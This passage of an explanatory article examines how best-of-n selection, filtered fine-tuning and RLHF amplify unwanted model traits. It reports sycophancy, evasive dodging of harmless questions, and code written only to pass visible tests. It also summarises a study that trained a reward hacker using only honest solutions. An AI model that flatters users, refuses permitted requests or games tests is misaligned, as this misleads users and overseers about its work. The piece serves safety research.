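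Developers can also miss sycophancy in their ordinary checks. Lambert recounts in a lecture that OpenAI tuned an April 2025 update to GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings. The model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had not caught the problem in its offline evaluations or in its A/B tests, which compare versions on live users. This was a training update, not best-of-n sampling, but a team that judges its choice of n by user approval could make the same mistake.

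### Evasiveness and length

A preference model for harmlessness can give high scores to answers that avoid the question. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had people try to get harmful answers from several kinds of model. This was hard when a harmlessness preference model selected the answers, but often because the answers were evasive.

If a model dodges 5% of questions and a dodge always gets the highest score, best-of-16 returns a dodge 56% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 16 samples is a dodge. This may be acceptable when the user asks for help with a crime, but the selector would also favour dodging a harmless question about medication. Adding a helpfulness score, as DeepMind did for Sparrow, means a useful answer can outscore a dodge. To check the balance, a developer has to measure both how often the system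 refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones.

Length usually changes more gradually. If length and score are jointly normal, the selected answer's expected length is its expected score multiplied by the correlation between the two, with both measured in standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.3, best-of-16 adds 0.3 × 1.77, or 0.53 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of length is 80 words, selected answers are about 42 words longer than average at n = 16 and about 78 words longer at n = 1,000. The effect can be small, as it was for the BoNBoN model that imitated best-of-8.

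### What a filter leaves in the training data

Filtered fine-tuning teaches the model everything in the selected answers, including traits that the filter never examined. Suppose a filter passes some share of the answers with a trait and some share of those without it. A round of training that imitates the selected answers perfectly multiplies the odds of the trait by

pass rate with the trait / pass rate without it

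The table applies this to three hypothetical traits, with pass rates that stay the same in every round.

| Trait | Pass rate with it | Pass rate without it | Share at start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing instead of reasoning | 25% | 95% | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |
| An odd turn of phrase | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Writing code that only satisfies the visible tests | 100% | 50% | 2% | 3.9% | 40% |

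A filter that checks only final answers removes guessing, because guesses are usually wrong. After one round, though, more than a quarter of the correct answers in the training set are still lucky guesses. The filter has no effect on the odd phrase, but it spreads the cheating code because that code passes the tests more often than honest code does. Reinforcement learning that uses the same tests as its reward has the same problem.

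Removing every cheating answer may still not be enough. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, made a model more likely to cheat on coding problems by training it only on honest solutions. Their method, which they call re-contextualization, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to solve coding problems that include a faulty test, with an instruction that encourages it to pass the tests by any means.
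2. Remove every solution that cheats, for instance by treating the faulty test as a special case.
3. Train the model on the remaining solutions, without the instruction that encouraged cheating.

The trained model cheated more than before, even on problems like those in training. The solutions it was trained on were honest, but the reasoning before them still showed the influence of the instruction. Azarbal and colleagues found that the model mentioned a test case in 50% of these reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32% and noted that a test was wrong in 20%.

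For example, suppose that under the encouraging instruction, 50 of 100 traces focus on passing the tests, and 20 of those 50 end in cheating. Removing the 20 leaves 30 such traces among 80, or 38%. If only 5% of the model's traces are like this without the instruction, training on the remaining 80 makes them far more common, and some of the new ones may end in cheating. But each of those 30 traces also pairs this reasoning with an honest solution, which could teach the model not to cheat. That effect was evidently weaker here, though the experiment doesn't establish why.

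The study removed nearly all the cheating solutions from its data. A researcher searched one data set of only 146 examples by hand and found two or three cheating solutions that the automatic judge had missed. Few developers could check 600,000 examples by hand. The most direct precaution is to sample under the same instructions the model will have in training and use. A developer can also filter the reasoning, as Tencent did for its robotics model, although that filter checked for coherence and not for an intention to cheat.

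### The limit on rare outputs

The main argument that selection is safe relies on the limit described earlier, that best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was before.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a proposal for safer AI on a limit of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's "quantilizer" ranks the actions that a trusted source might take by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-ranked action. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. The top-quantile rule of Sriraman and Block is a quantilizer with the starting model as the trusted source.

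Taylor proved that a quantilizer is the best possible rule under a particular safety requirement. Suppose nobody knows which outputs are harmful or how harmful they are, but the expected harm must be at most t times that of the trusted source. The proof has two parts:

1. The harm might come entirely from one output, so no output may become more than t times as likely. If none does, the requirement holds for every possible pattern of harm.
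2. Within that limit, the way to get the highest average score is to make the top-scoring outputs exactly t times as likely until the probabilities sum to 1. This uses up the top 1/t of outputs, which is what a quantilizer with q = 1/t returns.

Best-of-n satisfies the same requirement with t = n but has a slightly lower proxy win rate.

The limit weakens quickly when a developer repeatedly trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, because k rounds amount to best-of-n^k. The table gives an example with n = 64 and perfect imitation, for an output that the starting model writes once in a million samples and the preference model always ranks first.

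| Rounds | Equivalent n | Probability of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.0064% |
| 2 | 4,096 | 0.41% |
| 3 | 262,144 | 23% |
| 4 | 16.8 million | Nearly 100% |

Best-of-n sampling over an agent's whole runs can make any given run at most n times as likely, but selecting at every step can raise its probability much more. For example, a run of ten steps, each with a probability of about 0.25, has an overall probability of about one in a million. Best-of-4 over whole runs returns it at most four times in a million. If the agent instead takes the best of four options at each step, and the selector always favours the steps in this run, the run occurs 2.3% of the time.

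The limit also doesn't usefully constrain common traits. If 2% of a model's answers flatter the user and the preference model ranks them highest, best-of-64 returns flattery 73% of the time. Sycophantic, evasive and long answers are all common enough that selection can make them much more or less frequent without exceeding the limit. Even rare outputs appear if enough people use the system. In 10 million answers, a one-in-a-million output appears about 10 times without selection and up to 640 times with best-of-64.

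### Is selection safer than reinforcement learning?

In December 2022, Buck Shlegeris wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* that he saw no reason to consider RLHF more dangerous than alternatives such as generating 100 outputs and having another model pick the best. The replies on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, contain most of the arguments on both sides.

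David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, argued that filtering is safer than reinforcement learning. Human raters prefer impressive-looking reasoning to "I don't know". In ordinary text, such reasoning is also somewhat more likely to be sound, and a language model trained on that text reproduces the correlation. Filtering for impressive answers therefore also favours sound ones somewhat. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and may train it to produce reasoning that looks impressive but isn't sound.

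Shlegeris replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also only reweights the starting model's existing answers, because its target is that model's distribution with high-scoring answers weighted up. Which method does more harm at a given score would then depend on how scores relate to true quality. He wasn't fully satisfied with this answer, because it relies on the penalty.

The ideal policy for KL-penalised training also limits how much more likely a rare output can become. If all scores lie within a range of width R, no answer becomes more than e^(R/β) times as likely as before. With R = 1 and β = 0.24, the limit is about 64, the same as for best-of-64. This limit is proved for the ideal policy, which a real training run may not reach. The same is true of fine-tuning on selected answers.

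If scores are unbounded, the penalty can fail badly. Another participant, LawrenceC, imagined a million normal sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. Picking at random among sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries. Under the exponential weights, keeping its probability below 1% requires a β of about 10,900. At that β, the best normal sentence is less than 1% more likely than the worst, so the penalty blocks nearly all improvement.

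Sam Marks offered a toy model that supports Dalrymple's position. In it, a language model has three components. A produces content that is true and persuasive, B produces content that is only true, and C produces content that is only persuasive. An output mixes the three in some proportion, and the scorer measures only persuasiveness. For illustration, suppose the components start with equal shares and their strengths each have a standard deviation of 1, with averages of 1 for A and B and 1.2 for C.

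| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| Reinforcement learning that adjusts only the shares | 1.20 | 0 |

Best-of-4 raises truth because a persuasive output is often one in which A is high. Reinforcement learning makes the output entirely C, since C is the easiest source of persuasiveness. If A's average were 1.2 and C's were 1, reinforcement learning would make the output entirely A, and truth would rise to 1.2, more than under best-of-4. If C's average were 10, selection would need an impossible number of samples to match the persuasiveness of reinforcement learning.

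Marks put little weight on the example. It assumes a model that can't represent the ideal KL-penalised policy, and it doesn't explain why best-of-n over-optimises in practice. Paul Christiano pointed out that training can't make the model in the example both more truthful and more persuasive, while selecting from many samples achieves both. Real models may be limited in this way, but that is a conjecture.

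Erik Jenner accepted that training can break a correlation that selection would preserve, but doubted that selection is safe at equal strength. Selection may look safer only because people rarely select hard enough to match a trained model's scores. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning often finds outputs more than 30 nats from the starting model. Reaching them by selection would take about 10 trillion samples, which nobody draws. He saw no reason to think best-of-10-trillion would be safe. Rohin Shah thought strong selection could even be worse in one respect, because it has to rely on increasingly extreme samples, while training can find a new way to score well.

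The available measurements don't settle the question. Shlegeris cited Gao and colleagues' finding that true quality depends on the proxy score in a similar way under both methods, although he didn't think it was much evidence about the long term. Dalrymple objected that the "gold" score in that experiment stands in for a human rater's quick judgement, while he was concerned about the gap between that judgement and what a group of experts would conclude with unlimited time. The sycophancy experiments come closer to addressing his concern, but none compares the two methods with the same starting model, prompts and proxy score.

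Later posts mostly restate one side. In *Take 13*, Charlie Steiner prefers conditioning to RLHF for language models. Conditioning here means training a model on text labelled with human ratings, then prompting it for highly rated text. He is unsure which method is better for agents that act in the world. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* argues that reinforcement learning is inherently adversarial because the learner seeks out the rater's mistakes, and that this is worst when the learner also controls which outputs the rater sees. By contrast, it argues, supervised training on data that is 99% good should produce behaviour that is about 99% good.

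That argument is reasonable for data that people have written or checked, but not for data that a preference model has selected, because strong selection can make a rare mistake common in the training set.
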